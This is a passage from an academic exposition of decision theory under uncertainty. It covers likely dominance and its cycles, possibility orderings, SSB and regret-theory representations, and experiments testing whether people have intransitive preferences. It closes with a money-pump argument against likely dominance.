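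The tie between the last two states is consistent with transitive strict preference, but P1 excludes it too. Two equally likely states are enough to see why. Suppose a coin is fair, and consider these acts:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 2 |
| h | 2 | 1 |

The agent is indifferent between f and g, and between g and h, because in each pair, each act gives the better outcome on one side of the coin. But f dominates h, so the agent prefers f to h. An agent that follows likely dominance, satisfies P1 and distinguishes three outcomes therefore cannot regard a coin as fair.

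Beliefs of this kind are very unusual. The most likely state has a probability above 1/2, the states after the first two have a combined probability below 1/4, and each further state takes up at least half of the remaining probability. With ten states, the least likely has a probability below 1/512. An agent with such beliefs cannot regard the states as equally likely, however little it knows about them.

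The agent's decisions are lexicographic. It prefers the act that does better in the most likely state, and if the acts tie there, it compares them in the next most likely state, and so on. No advantage in less likely states can make up for even a slight disadvantage in a more likely one.

Kenneth Arrow proved a result of the same form for voting in 1951. With three or more candidates, a voting rule must be a dictatorship if it always produces a transitive collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two candidates solely by how the voters rank those two. The dictator corresponds to the most likely state in the decision problem.

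### Possibility orderings

Since P1 leaves so little, Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade weakened it by requiring transitivity only of strict preference, which readmits ties between states. The event rankings that then fit likely dominance are possibility orderings, which David Lewis had studied in 1973. A possibility ordering ranks each event by its most plausible state. Event A is at least as plausible as B if, for every state in B, A contains a state at least as plausible.

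Combining equally plausible states therefore does not produce a more plausible event. If the faces of a die are equally plausible, an even number is no more plausible than a three. A possibility ordering is also not a comparative probability, because adding a sufficiently plausible event to two others makes them equally plausible, even if one was more plausible before.

The two forms of likely dominance therefore no longer agree. The 1997 version counts tied states on both sides. If the acts tie in a most plausible state, the two sides are equally plausible, so the agent is indifferent even when f dominates g. Comparing [f > g] with [g > f] avoids this because it leaves out the ties.

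Under this second form, the agent compares f and g in the most plausible states where they differ. It prefers f if f does better in all of those states, and is indifferent if f does better in some and g in others. When no two states are equally plausible, this is the same as the lexicographic rule.

This rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose f ≻ g and g ≻ h, and consider the most plausible states in which the three acts are not all equally good. In all more plausible states, the three acts tie. At this level, g never does better than f, and h never does better than g, so h never does better than f. In at least one of these states, f does better than h. Hence f ≻ h. Dubois and colleagues had reached the same result in 1997 by dividing the states into 13 classes. They also found that these preferences are complete and satisfy P2 to P5, so the only departure from Savage's first five postulates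 is that indifference is not transitive.

An example with two outcomes, adapted from a proof by Camacho and Pino Pérez, shows that indifference can fail to be transitive. Let states a and b be equally plausible, and c less plausible. The agent is indifferent between a bet on "a or c" and a bet on b, and between a bet on b and a bet on a. But it prefers the bet on "a or c" to the bet on a, because the first bet dominates the second.

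*Qualitative Decision Theory* proves the converse as a representation theorem. Suppose an agent can rank all outcomes, distinguishes at least three of them, satisfies P3 and ordinal invariance, and has transitive strict preferences. Then there is a set of possibility orderings such that f ≻ g if and only if every ordering in the set ranks [f > g] above [g > f]. The negligibility property is crucial to the proof because it prevents less plausible events from combining to outweigh a more plausible one.

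Sometimes the set must contain more than one ordering. An agent may consider a more plausible than b but have no view about how c compares with either. A single ordering cannot express this, because ranking c level with a, for example, would put it above b. The set can express it with two orderings that agree only about a and b, one ranking a above b above c and the other ranking c above a above b.

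Fargier and Perny describe the outcome as an oligarchy, another idea from voting theory. There is a unique group of states such that the agent prefers one act to another whenever it does better in all of them, and never prefers an act that does worse in any of them. If every state belongs to the group, the agent strictly prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well in every state. An agent that considers the faces of a die equally plausible is thus indifferent between a bet on a six and a bet that pays on every other face.

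Researchers in artificial intelligence already used possibility orderings to reason with rules that have exceptions. They took "birds normally fly" to mean that a flying bird is more plausible than a bird that doesn't fly. A further fact, such as that the bird is a penguin, can overturn the conclusion that it flies, so logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. If birds normally fly and normally build nests, one may conclude that they normally do both. This inference can fail if "normally" means "with probability above 1/2", since two claims that each have probability 0.6 may have a probability of only 0.2 of both being true. Possibility orderings do support the inference, for the same reason that they make the other tickets in Ann's lottery negligible. Dubois and his co-authors could thus derive a well-known logic of normality, due to Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor, from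 axioms about decisions, though their result was less welcome as advice on how to decide.

### The omelet under likely dominance

Suppose Savage's cook would rather wash a saucer than lose a good egg. The cook's ranking of the three acts if the egg is good is then the reverse of the ranking if it is rotten.

| State | Best act | Middle act | Worst act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egg is good | bowl | saucer | throw away |
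| The egg is rotten | throw away | saucer | bowl |

Under likely dominance, the cook prefers the bowl if she thinks the egg is more likely to be good, and prefers to throw the egg away if she thinks it is more likely to be rotten. If she thinks the two states are equally likely, she is indifferent among all three acts. She never prefers the saucer to both alternatives, although most cooks would use a saucer because they don't know whether the egg is good.

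Expected utility often recommends using the saucer. Suppose that, compared with the best act in the same state, washing a saucer loses 1 unit of utility, wasting a good egg loses 5 and ruining the omelet loses 50. Using the saucer loses 1 unit in either state. If p is the probability that the egg is good, the expected loss is 50(1 − p) for the bowl and 5p for throwing the egg away. The saucer is therefore the best choice whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.98.

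Describing the states in more detail can make the recommendation worse. Suppose the egg could be rotten for any of ten reasons, each slightly less plausible than the egg being good. Under a possibility ordering, a good egg is more plausible than a rotten one, so the cook breaks the egg into the bowl. If we used probabilities instead, a rotten egg could be nearly ten times as likely as a good one.

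Indifference does not amount to caution either. A cook who considers the two states equally plausible has no preference between the bowl and the saucer, even if a rotten egg in the bowl would also poison the guests. Dubois and colleagues had already concluded in 1997 that the method was "either very little decisive" or led to very risky decisions, even though its basic principles looked sound. The later paper reached much the same conclusion.

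### When the lexicographic agent maximizes expected utility

It would be natural to suppose that such a reckless agent must violate expected utility theory. With finitely many outcomes, it need not. Take three states in order of plausibility and three outcomes, ranked 0, 1 and 2. Give the states weights of 9, 3 and 1, and score an act with outcomes r₁, r₂ and r₃ by

9r₁ + 3r₂ + r₃.

An advantage in the first state adds at least 9 points, while the most that another act can gain in the other two states is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 points. Likewise, an advantage in the second state adds at least 3 points, against at most 2 in the third. The lexicographic agent therefore always prefers the act with the higher score. The scores work like three-digit numbers in base 3, where earlier digits take precedence. Dividing the weights by 13 gives probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, so the agent maximizes expected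 utility with these probabilities and utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

Big-stepped probabilities are not always steep enough for this purpose. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the same utilities, an act with outcomes 1, 0, 0 scores 4 and one with outcomes 0, 2, 2 scores 6, but the lexicographic agent prefers the first. Likely dominance describes the agent correctly with either set of weights, because it never multiplies them by the size of a gain.

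The more outcomes the agent distinguishes, the more extreme the probabilities have to be. With m outcomes, the smallest difference in utility between neighbouring outcomes is at most 1/(m − 1) of the difference between the best and the worst. The first state must therefore have a probability above (m − 1)/m for this smallest advantage in that state to outweigh the greatest possible disadvantage in all the others. This threshold is 2/3 for three outcomes and 0.99 for a hundred.

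If there are infinitely many outcomes, no probability below 1 is high enough. A probability of 1 doesn't work either, because the agent would then ignore the other states even when the acts tie in the first state. So expected utility fails for payoffs that form a continuum, such as every amount of money between 0 and 1.

In that case no numerical score can represent the preferences, even though they are complete and transitive. For each amount t between 0 and 1, the agent prefers an act that pays t in the first state and 1 in the others to an act that pays t in the first state and 0 in the others. An interval would therefore separate the scores of the two acts. Intervals for different amounts could not overlap, because the agent always prefers the act with the larger t. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many amounts but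 only countably many fractions.

### Attempts to weaken the axioms

Fargier and Perny called their own results "rather negative" and looked for an axiom to give up. Dropping P3 would let the ranking of outcomes vary from state to state, but this doesn't help because the agent still has to combine those rankings into one. Requiring transitivity only among acts that someone could perform doesn't help either, if these include every act on some three non-null states and three outcomes. Requiring only that preferences be acyclic is not much better, because some state still has a veto, meaning that the agent never prefers an act that does worse in that state.

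They therefore proposed weakening ordinal invariance by letting the comparison of f and g depend on a third act. Let r be a reference act that sets the level the agent hopes to reach in each state. The agent prefers f to g if f is more likely than g to do at least as well as r. This rule needs no numerical probabilities or utilities, and it is transitive whenever the likelihood ranking of events is, because each act is ranked by the likelihood of a single event, namely that it does at least as well as r.

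Suppose r pays 2 in every state. In the cycle with three equally likely states, each act pays at least 2 with probability 2/3, so the agent is indifferent among them. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, f pays at least 2 with probability 0.75, g with probability 0.65 and h with probability 0.6. The agent now prefers f to h. Every expected utility maximizer who likes larger payoffs has the same preference, but likely dominance does not rank f above h.

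The rule is transitive because it turns every act into a bet with the same two outcomes, good enough or not good enough. This is also its weakness, since an agent with this reference act doesn't care whether it receives 2 or 3 for certain, although it ranks 3 above 2 as an outcome.

Under another of their proposals, the agent finds f at least as good as g if, for each outcome x, f is at least as likely as g to yield x or something better. This corresponds to stochastic dominance in economics. It distinguishes 2 from 3, but it leaves some acts incomparable. With the same unequal probabilities, f is better than both g and h, but the rule does not rank g against h, because g is more likely to pay at least 2 and h is more likely to pay 3.

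Lehmann (2014), in *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, which first appeared in 1996, weakens Savage's axioms differently, by letting preferences be incomplete while keeping indifference transitive. In his example, an agent knows that one coin is fair and that a second coin lands heads more often than a third, but knows nothing else about those two. The agent may be undecided between betting on the first coin and betting on either of the others, and still prefer the second to the third. This doesn't violate transitivity, because being undecided is different from being indifferent.

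Lehmann also allows one event to be negligible compared with another, meaning that it makes no difference to preferences when the agent considers the two together. His theory does not require negligible events, because agents that maximize expected value also satisfy his axioms, which do not include ordinal invariance. Under ordinal invariance and transitive strict preference, however, an agent with more than two non-null states must either have negligible events or give up almost all its preferences.

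### The exact condition for transitivity

Camacho and Pino Pérez kept the rule unchanged and worked out exactly which rankings of events make it fully transitive. When there are three outcomes ranked one above another and no event is less likely than the impossible event, likely dominance is transitive if and only if the ranking of events satisfies two conditions. One is a mild condition called weak monotony. If A is at least as likely as a disjoint event B, this remains true when A grows without overlapping B, or when B shrinks.

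Property T is the demanding condition. Suppose A and B are disjoint, and so are C and D. If A ≽ B and C ≽ D, then the part of A ∪ C outside B ∪ D must be at least as likely as B ∪ D.

To see where this comes from, let A be [f > g], B be [g > f], C be [g > h] and D be [h > g]. In the part of A ∪ C outside B ∪ D, f does at least as well as g, g does at least as well as h, and at least one of them does strictly better, so f does better than h. In B ∪ D, g does better than f or h does better than g, and h may do better than f throughout. Transitivity must hold even then, so the part of A ∪ C outside B ∪ D must be at least as likely as B ∪ D.

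A fair coin is incompatible with Property T. Let A and D be heads, and B and C tails. Every state in A ∪ C is also in B ∪ D, so Property T would make the impossible event as likely as the certain one. The same argument rules out a tie between any two disjoint non-null events, including the tie between the last two states of a big-stepped probability. Possibility orderings with equally plausible states are also incompatible with the property, although Camacho and Pino Pérez confirm that the strict preferences these orderings produce are transitive.

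Later papers looked for rankings that leave the agent indifferent less often. *Leximax relations in decision making through the dominance plausible rule* starts from the complaint that possibility orderings do not discriminate enough between acts. Camacho and Pino Pérez (2021), in *Decision-making through Dominance Plausible Rule*, characterize the rule for several classes of plausibility rankings. But greater discrimination can bring the cycles back. One natural refinement compares two events by their most plausible states, then by their next most plausible states if those are level, and so on. If one event runs out of states first, the other is more plausible. In their earlier paper, Camacho and Pino Pérez tested this refinement on six states, here with payoffs in place of their abstract outcomes:

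| State | Plausibility | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | highest | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a₂ | highest | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a₃ | highest | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b₁ | middle | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b₂ | middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| c₁ | lowest | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Act g does better than f in one state of highest plausibility and one of middle plausibility, while f does better in one of highest and one of lowest, so g ≻ f. Act f does better than h in two states of highest plausibility, and h does better in one, so f ≻ h. Act h does better than g in two states of highest plausibility, and g does better in one, so h ≻ g. The refinement gives events the same ranking as a probability that assigns 6/23 to each of the first three states, 2/23 to each of the next two and 1/23 to the last. Equally plausible states add up again, and the agent's preferences form the cycle g ≻ f ≻ h ≻ g.

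## Formulas that represent cyclic preferences

Expected utility assigns each act a score. Scores can represent only a weak order, so expected utility cannot represent cyclic preferences. A formula that instead assigns a number to each pair of acts can represent either a cycle or an ordering.

### A number for each pair of acts

Suppose an agent compares two acts one state at a time. Let Φ(x, y) measure how strongly a state counts in favor of an act that yields x there when the alternative yields y. The agent then averages over the states:

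f ≽ g if and only if P(s₁)Φ(f(s₁), g(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)Φ(f(sₙ), g(sₙ)) ≥ 0.

The only requirement on Φ is skew symmetry, Φ(x, y) = −Φ(y, x), which means that whatever counts in favor of one act counts equally against the other. So Φ(x, x) = 0, and states in which both acts have the same outcome add nothing to the sum. We write V(f, g) for this sum. Then V(g, f) = −V(f, g), and the agent prefers f to g when V(f, g) is positive.

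The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed this approach in the 1980s. His *SSB utility theory* (1984) covers lotteries with known probabilities ("SSB" stands for "skew-symmetric bilinear"). It drops von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity and independence axioms but keeps others, such as continuity. In this theory, Φ is unique except for its scale. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) extends the approach to acts that assign a lottery to each state, and gives axioms from which both Φ and the probabilities follow.

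An agent that the formula describes satisfies almost all of Savage's first five postulates:

- Its preferences are complete, because V(f, g) is always either at least zero or at most zero.
- It satisfies the sure-thing principle, because fAh and gAh tie outside A, whatever h is.
- It satisfies P3, because V(xAf, yAf) = P(A)Φ(x, y), which has the same sign for every event A with positive probability.
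- It satisfies P4, because V(xAy, xBy) = [P(A) − P(B)]Φ(x, y), so for any prizes with x ≻ y, the agent prefers to bet on the more probable event.
- It satisfies P5 unless Φ is zero everywhere.

Only transitivity can fail.

### Expected utility, regret theory and likely dominance

Let u be a utility function on outcomes, and let d = u(x) − u(y). Three well-known rules differ only in how Φ depends on d.

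If Φ(x, y) = d, then V(f, g) = EU(f) − EU(g), and the agent maximizes expected utility.

If Φ(x, y) is 1 when d is positive, −1 when d is negative and 0 when d is zero, then V(f, g) is the probability that f does better minus the probability that g does better. The agent then follows likely dominance if its ranking of events fits the probability P.

David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. It departs from expected utility in the opposite direction. It assumes that people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they turned down, and particularly dislike large regrets. So Φ(x, y) = Q(d), where Q is convex for positive d and Q(−d) = −Q(d). Convexity means a difference of 2 counts for more than twice as much as a difference of 1.

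The cycle on three equally likely states shows how the rules differ. Across the states, f pays 3, 2, 1; g pays 2, 1, 3; and h pays 1, 3, 2. Compared with g, f gains 1 in two states and loses 2 in the other, as does g compared with h, and h compared with f, so V has the same value in all three comparisons. The values below use utility equal to payoff and, as an example of regret theory, Q(d) = d² for positive d.

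| Rule | Each gain of 1 counts | The loss of 2 counts | V(f, g) = V(g, h) = V(h, f) | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | −2 | 0 | f ∼ g, g ∼ h, h ∼ f |
| Regret theory | 1 | −4 | −2/3 | g ≻ f, h ≻ g, f ≻ h |
| Likely dominance | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | f ≻ g, g ≻ h, h ≻ f |

So regret theory also produces a cycle, but in the opposite direction. An agent that follows likely dominance takes the two small gains, while one that follows regret theory avoids the single large loss.

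These directions don't depend on utility being equal to payoff. Let a be the difference in utility between payoffs of 1 and 2, and b the difference between payoffs of 2 and 3. Under regret theory, V(f, g) = [Q(a) + Q(b) − Q(a + b)]/3. If Q is strictly convex, this is negative for every a and b, because two separate differences then count for less than one difference equal to their sum.

Setting Q(d) = dᵏ for positive d also gives rules in between. If the payoffs are equally spaced, V(f, g) = (2 − 2ᵏ)/3. The rule is likely dominance when k = 0 and expected utility when k = 1. Every k below 1 gives the same cycle as likely dominance, and every k above 1 gives the cycle of regret theory.

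Expected utility is the only case without cycles. To prove this, replace the payoffs 3, 2 and 1 in the table with any outcomes x, y and z. All three comparisons then have the value

[Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) + Φ(z, x)]/3.

If Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) + Φ(z, x) is positive or negative, the agent has a cycle, so transitivity requires the sum to be zero. Since Φ(z, x) = −Φ(x, z) by skew symmetry, Φ(x, z) = Φ(x, y) + Φ(y, z) for all outcomes x, y and z. For any fixed outcome o, let u(x) = Φ(x, o). Then Φ(x, y) = Φ(x, o) + Φ(o, y) = u(x) − u(y), so the formula reduces to expected utility.

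The proof requires three equally likely events. Without them, the agent can have transitive preferences that expected utility cannot represent. For example, likely dominance produces such preferences when probabilities are big-stepped and payoffs form a continuum.

Likely dominance and regret theory both depart from expected utility, and both can lead an agent to choose an act with a plainly worse distribution of payoffs. When the states have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, g and h both have worse distributions than f. Yet likely dominance favors h over f, and regret theory with Q(d) = d² favors g over f, because V(f, g) = 0.4 + 0.35 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25.

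### Comparing differences without adding them

The additive formula still requires numerical probabilities and an exact value of Φ for each pair of outcomes. Bouyssou and Pirlot showed how much one can do without them. In their general model,

f ≽ g if and only if F(p(f(s₁), g(s₁)), …, p(f(sₙ), g(sₙ))) ≥ 0.

Here p is skew-symmetric, like Φ, and measures the difference between two outcomes. F combines the differences from all the states into an overall comparison. The only requirements are that F never falls when one of the differences rises, and that it is at least zero when all the differences are zero. The weighted sum is therefore only one possible F.

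Preferences in this model can be incomplete as well as cyclic. For example, let F be 0 if none of the differences is negative and −1 otherwise. The agent then weakly prefers f to g only if f is at least as good as g in every state. It cannot compare two acts if each is better than the other in some state.

Bouyssou and Pirlot determine which preferences fit the model by using preferences between acts to rank differences between outcomes. Suppose f ≽ g, and in some state f yields 2 and g yields 1. Now change f's outcome in that state to 3. If such a change never overturns a weak preference, for any pair of acts and any state, then the advantage of 3 over 1 is at least as large as the advantage of 2 over 1. At least when there are finitely or countably many outcomes, the agent's preferences fit the model if the agent is indifferent between each act and itself, any two differences can be compared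 in this way, and swapping the outcomes within each difference reverses the ranking.

Likely dominance is the special case in which the ranking of differences has at most three levels: better, equal and worse. An expected utility maximizer usually distinguishes many more. With payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 and equal steps in utility, there are five levels, from a gain of 2 to a loss of 2. With ten outcomes there can be as many as 91, because each of the 90 ordered pairs of different outcomes may have its own level, and ties add one more.

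This characterization identifies the main peculiarity of likely dominance, its insensitivity to the size of differences, better than the rule's cycles do. Regret theory also produces cycles, although it is very sensitive to the size of differences. Likely dominance with big-stepped probabilities has no cycles, but it still treats a gain of a million like a gain of one. Bouyssou and Pirlot use conditions that do not concern transitivity. They consider their account more informative than one based on ordinal invariance, because ordinal invariance applies only to likely dominance, while most of their conditions also hold for expected utility.

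Because the model is so general, preferences determine p and F only loosely. An agent's preferences may fix the order of the differences while leaving their sizes almost entirely open, so the numbers are less informative than probabilities and utilities. The model implies the sure-thing principle, so it cannot describe people who make Allais's choices. It also allows the outcomes themselves to form a cycle, which is harder to accept than a cycle of acts. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore describe a stricter version in which p depends on a utility for each outcome.

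### Random choices that no act defeats

A representation of cyclic preferences does not determine what the agent should choose. If f, g and h are all available, the agent prefers some other act to whichever one it picks. Fishburn's answer was to let the agent choose at random. For any finite menu of acts, there is a random mixture to which the agent prefers no act on the menu. This has a short proof from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Fishburn (1988) connects with choice from cyclic preferences in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*.

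Let the menu be f₁, …, fₘ, and let a mixture select each act fᵢ with probability λᵢ. Its value against an act fⱼ is the average

λ₁V(f₁, fⱼ) + … + λₘV(fₘ, fⱼ).

The mixture is undefeated if this average is at least zero for every fⱼ on the menu. Its value against any other mixture of these acts is then also at least zero, because that value is an average of its values against the individual acts.

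In a two-player game, Row and Column each pick an act from the menu without seeing the other's choice. If Row picks fᵢ and Column picks fⱼ, Column pays Row V(fᵢ, fⱼ), and a negative amount means Row pays. By the minimax theorem, there is a number v such that Row has a mixture that wins at least v on average whatever Column does, and Column has a mixture that limits Row's average winnings to at most v whatever Row does.

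Because V is skew-symmetric, the game is the same for both players. If v were positive, Column could copy Row's mixture and also guarantee a win on average, but the players cannot both win on average when one pays the other. If v were negative, Row could copy Column's mixture, which would lead to the same contradiction. So v = 0, and Row's mixture has a value of at least zero against every act, as required.

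For likely dominance and the three-state cycle, let a, b and c be the probabilities of selecting f, g and h. Each preference in the cycle has strength 1/3, so the mixture's values are:

- (c − b)/3 against f,
- (a − c)/3 against g,
- (b − a)/3 against h.

All three values must be at least zero, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. The only solution is a = b = c = 1/3. Under regret theory, the three inequalities are reversed, but the solution is the same. Under expected utility, every value is zero, so any mixture satisfies the condition.

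When the preferences in a cycle of three acts differ in strength, the undefeated mixture selects each act with a probability proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. If the state probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, then V(f, g) = 0.5, V(g, h) = 0.3 and V(h, f) = 0.2, so the mixture selects f with probability 0.3, g with probability 0.2 and h with probability 0.5. Its expected payoff is 2.00, while f alone has an expected payoff of 2.15. Randomizing thus provides an option to choose, but it does not make likely dominance take into account how good each act's own payoffs are.

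The calculation is still easy with larger menus, because the conditions on the mixture are linear inequalities. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows how to find optimal choices by linear programming once a decision is written as a table. Transitive preferences also allow the usual shortcut for decisions in several steps, working backwards through the decision tree from the last choice. Voting theorists call an undefeated mixture a maximal lottery, and researchers have applied the idea to training language models.

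The proof assumes that the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its acts. This requires the agent to treat the result of the random draw as part of the state, independent of everything else, and apply the same formula to the enlarged set of states. Suppose it rolls a die to choose among f, g and h with equal probability. The three possible choices and the three original states give nine equally likely combinations. The mixture does better than f in three of them, worse in three and equally well in three, so the agent is indifferent between the mixture and f. But an agent that can only rank events in the original three states has no ranking of events that also depend on the roll, and likely dominance alone does not determine one.

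Once the agent has made the draw, it will prefer another option to whichever one the die selects. If the die selects g, for example, the agent prefers f. The mixture is undefeated only as long as the agent does not reopen the choice after the draw.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Regret theory was meant to describe how people choose, and some researchers have proposed likely dominance for the same purpose. The classic evidence for cyclic preferences in people comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered people pairs of gambles in which the larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning, and found that some participants' majority choices over repeated trials formed a cycle.

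Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that such data don't show cyclic preferences. They imagine a professor who meets a student at the alumni center, the library or the coffee shop, and always prefers whichever is nearer. She teaches next to a different one on each of three days. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. Her preferences are transitive on each day, and the cycle appears only when her choices from all three days are combined, as Condorcet's cycle does when voters' preferences are combined.

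Varying preferences can explain only some patterns of choice. A transitive ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x. So if each choice reflects some transitive ranking without ties, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x can add up to at most 2. The professor's add up to exactly 2. Someone who chose x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent of the time and z over x 30 percent of the time would exceed the limit, with a total of 2.1.

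Regenwetter and colleagues tested this limit on 107 earlier data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Only 12 exceeded it, four of them by a statistically significant margin, which is about what chance would produce at the 5 percent level. They also reanalyzed Tversky's main experiment, in which eight people, selected from 18 because they seemed prone to cycle, chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. Six exceeded the limit, but only one significantly. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened students chose 20 times between each pair in three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets exceeded the limit significantly, both from the same student.

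The test can miss cyclic preferences, though. If half of a group has the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x and the other half has the reverse cycle, each option wins half of its comparisons. The three probabilities then add up to 1.5, well below the limit, even though nobody has transitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues showed that most of the earlier data are compatible with transitive preferences, but this doesn't show that the preferences were transitive.

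Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles with gambles built to produce them. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three independent gambles, ten of them new designs and one a control. The set that produced the most cycles was this one:

| Gamble | Three equally likely prizes | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

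X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3 and Z beats X with probability 5/9, so likely dominance gives the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X. The students chose from every pair, ranked each set of three, did an unrelated task, and then repeated the choices and rankings. The experimenters paid each student according to one randomly drawn question.

In the ten new sets, 26.5 percent of the choice patterns were cyclic, compared with 6 percent in the control. Every student had at least one cycle. For the gambles in the table, 59 students made cyclic choices in the first round and 60 in the second.

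But most of the cycles went in the opposite direction to the one likely dominance predicts. All 59 of the first-round cycles for these gambles were Y ≻ X, Z ≻ Y and X ≻ Z. Over the ten sets, cycles in this direction outnumbered the predicted ones by 19 to 7. Regret theory can explain the more common direction. Suppose that prizes of £3, £5, £10, £15 and £27 have utilities of 0, 0.13, 0.45, 0.7 and 1. With Q(d) = d², regret theory then favors Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

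Butler and Pogrebna give several reasons to think the cycles were more than careless choices. In the ten new sets, students gave the same three answers in both rounds on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cyclic. The 51 students who changed their answers least averaged 6.16 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.63 for the other 49.

The rankings also test transitivity, because anyone with transitive preferences who ranks Y best of the three gambles must prefer it to Z. The students ranked Y first 48.5 percent of the time, but chose it over Z only 35.5 percent of the time when offered just those two. Transitive preferences that vary at random cannot produce this result if they vary in the same way in both tasks. They may have varied differently, since adding X could change how people see Y and Z. Such an effect would still be a problem for the usual theory,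 but a different problem from a cycle.

Errors can also mimic cycles when some questions are harder than others. If everyone ranks X above Y above Z, but 40 percent press the wrong button when comparing X with Z, then 40 percent will appear to have a cycle. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, allowed for this by assuming that each participant has one true pattern of preferences and each question has its own error rate. He estimated the error rates from how often people changed their answers between rounds.

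He found convincing evidence of true cycles in three of the 11 sets, all in the direction opposite to likely dominance. For the gambles in the table, he estimated that 51 percent of students truly had that cycle, although the model fitted this set poorly. The estimates for the other two sets, which the model fitted well, were 34 and 38 percent. No student repeated the likely dominance cycle in any of the three sets. *Testing Transitivity* gives the averages from this reanalysis as about 18 percent for the opposite cycle and 11 percent for the likely dominance cycle. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the results generally supported the original findings, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to either direction.

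Later experiments found fewer cycles. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, describes a study in which 22 people answered each question about four of the original sets 60 times. Most had transitive preferences. One person's choices fitted the likely dominance cycle, and six others sometimes showed signs of cyclic preferences in at least one set. In the new, larger experiment, 220 people answered each question four times, and only about 3 percent of preference patterns were cyclic after correction for errors. Birnbaum concedes that a skeptic could dismiss this rate as too low to build a theory on. The high rates found in 2018 therefore seem to depend on the particular gambles and participants, and likely dominance describes very few people.

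In the same experiments, some participants also chose a gamble that paid less than the alternative for two colors of marble and no more for the third. The rate of such choices ranged from 4 to 18 percent over all participants. Among those who usually preferred safe gambles, it ranged from 28 to 45 percent when the safer gamble was the dominated one. Likely dominance and regret theory both rule out these choices because they respect statewise dominance. Birnbaum suspects that the participants were looking for the safer gamble without comparing the prizes color by color.

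## A money pump against likely dominance

An agent that follows likely dominance never chooses a dominated act over the act that dominates it. But a series of trades can still leave the agent with a dominated act, because the agent compares acts two at a time and its preferences can form a cycle.

### Three trades and a sure loss

In the same three equally likely states, f pays 3, 2 and 1, g pays 2, 1 and 3, and h pays 1, 3 and 2. The agent prefers f to g, g to h and h to f. Suppose it holds g, and a trader offers to swap one act for another for a fee of 0.5 per swap, charged in every state. We write f − 0.5 for the act that pays 0.5 less than f in every state.

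| Trade | The agent gives up | It receives | Better in | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g = (2, 1, 3) | f − 0.5 = (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) | states 1 and 2 | state 3 |
| 2 | f − 0.5 = (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) | h − 1 = (0, 2, 1) | states 2 and 3 | state 1 |
| 3 | h − 1 = (0, 2, 1) | g − 1.5 = (0.5, −0.5, 1.5) | states 1 and 3 | state 2 |

Each trade improves the payoff with probability 2/3, so the agent accepts all three. It then holds g again but has paid 1.5 in fees. Whichever state is true, it is 1.5 worse off than if it had refused to trade.

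In each trade, the agent gains 0.5 in two states and loses 2.5 in the third, so likely dominance favors the trade. The losing state is different each time, so after three trades the agent has two gains and one loss in every state, a net loss of 1.5.

The trader can start another round, since the same differences recur however much the agent has already paid. Any fee below 1 works, but at a fee of exactly 1 the gains disappear and the agent refuses to trade.

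An expected utility maximizer who prefers more money refuses the first trade at any fee, because f and g pay the same amounts with the same probabilities. A regret theory agent has the opposite cycle, so the trader must reverse the order of the offers. With utility equal to payoff and Q(d) = d², this agent accepts each swap only if the fee is below about 0.24. Likely dominance is easier to exploit in this example because the large loss counts for no more than a small one.

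The pump uses only three assumptions:

- The agent has the three pairwise preferences, and they survive the fee.
- It prefers more money to less in every state.
- It accepts any trade that takes it to an act it currently prefers, without considering later offers.

The money pump doesn't use a utility function. It relies on only one fact about likelihood, that any two of the states are together more likely than the third. The final loss doesn't depend even on that fact, because it occurs in every state.

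### What a fee does to tied states

The first of these assumptions is more open to question than it looks. Gustafsson (2022) assumes a general version of it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory. On this version, if an agent prefers X to Y, the agent must also prefer to Y some version of X that is certainly worse than X in a respect the agent cares about, such as money. The idea is that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so they should be willing to pay some amount, however small, to get X instead of Y.

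Likely dominance violates this premise when acts tie in some states. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 percent chance of burning down. Free insurance dominates no insurance, since it is better if there is a fire and no worse otherwise. The agent therefore takes it. But if the premium is one cent, buying the insurance leaves the agent worse off with probability 0.99, so the agent refuses. An agent that maximized expected payoff would pay up to $3,000.

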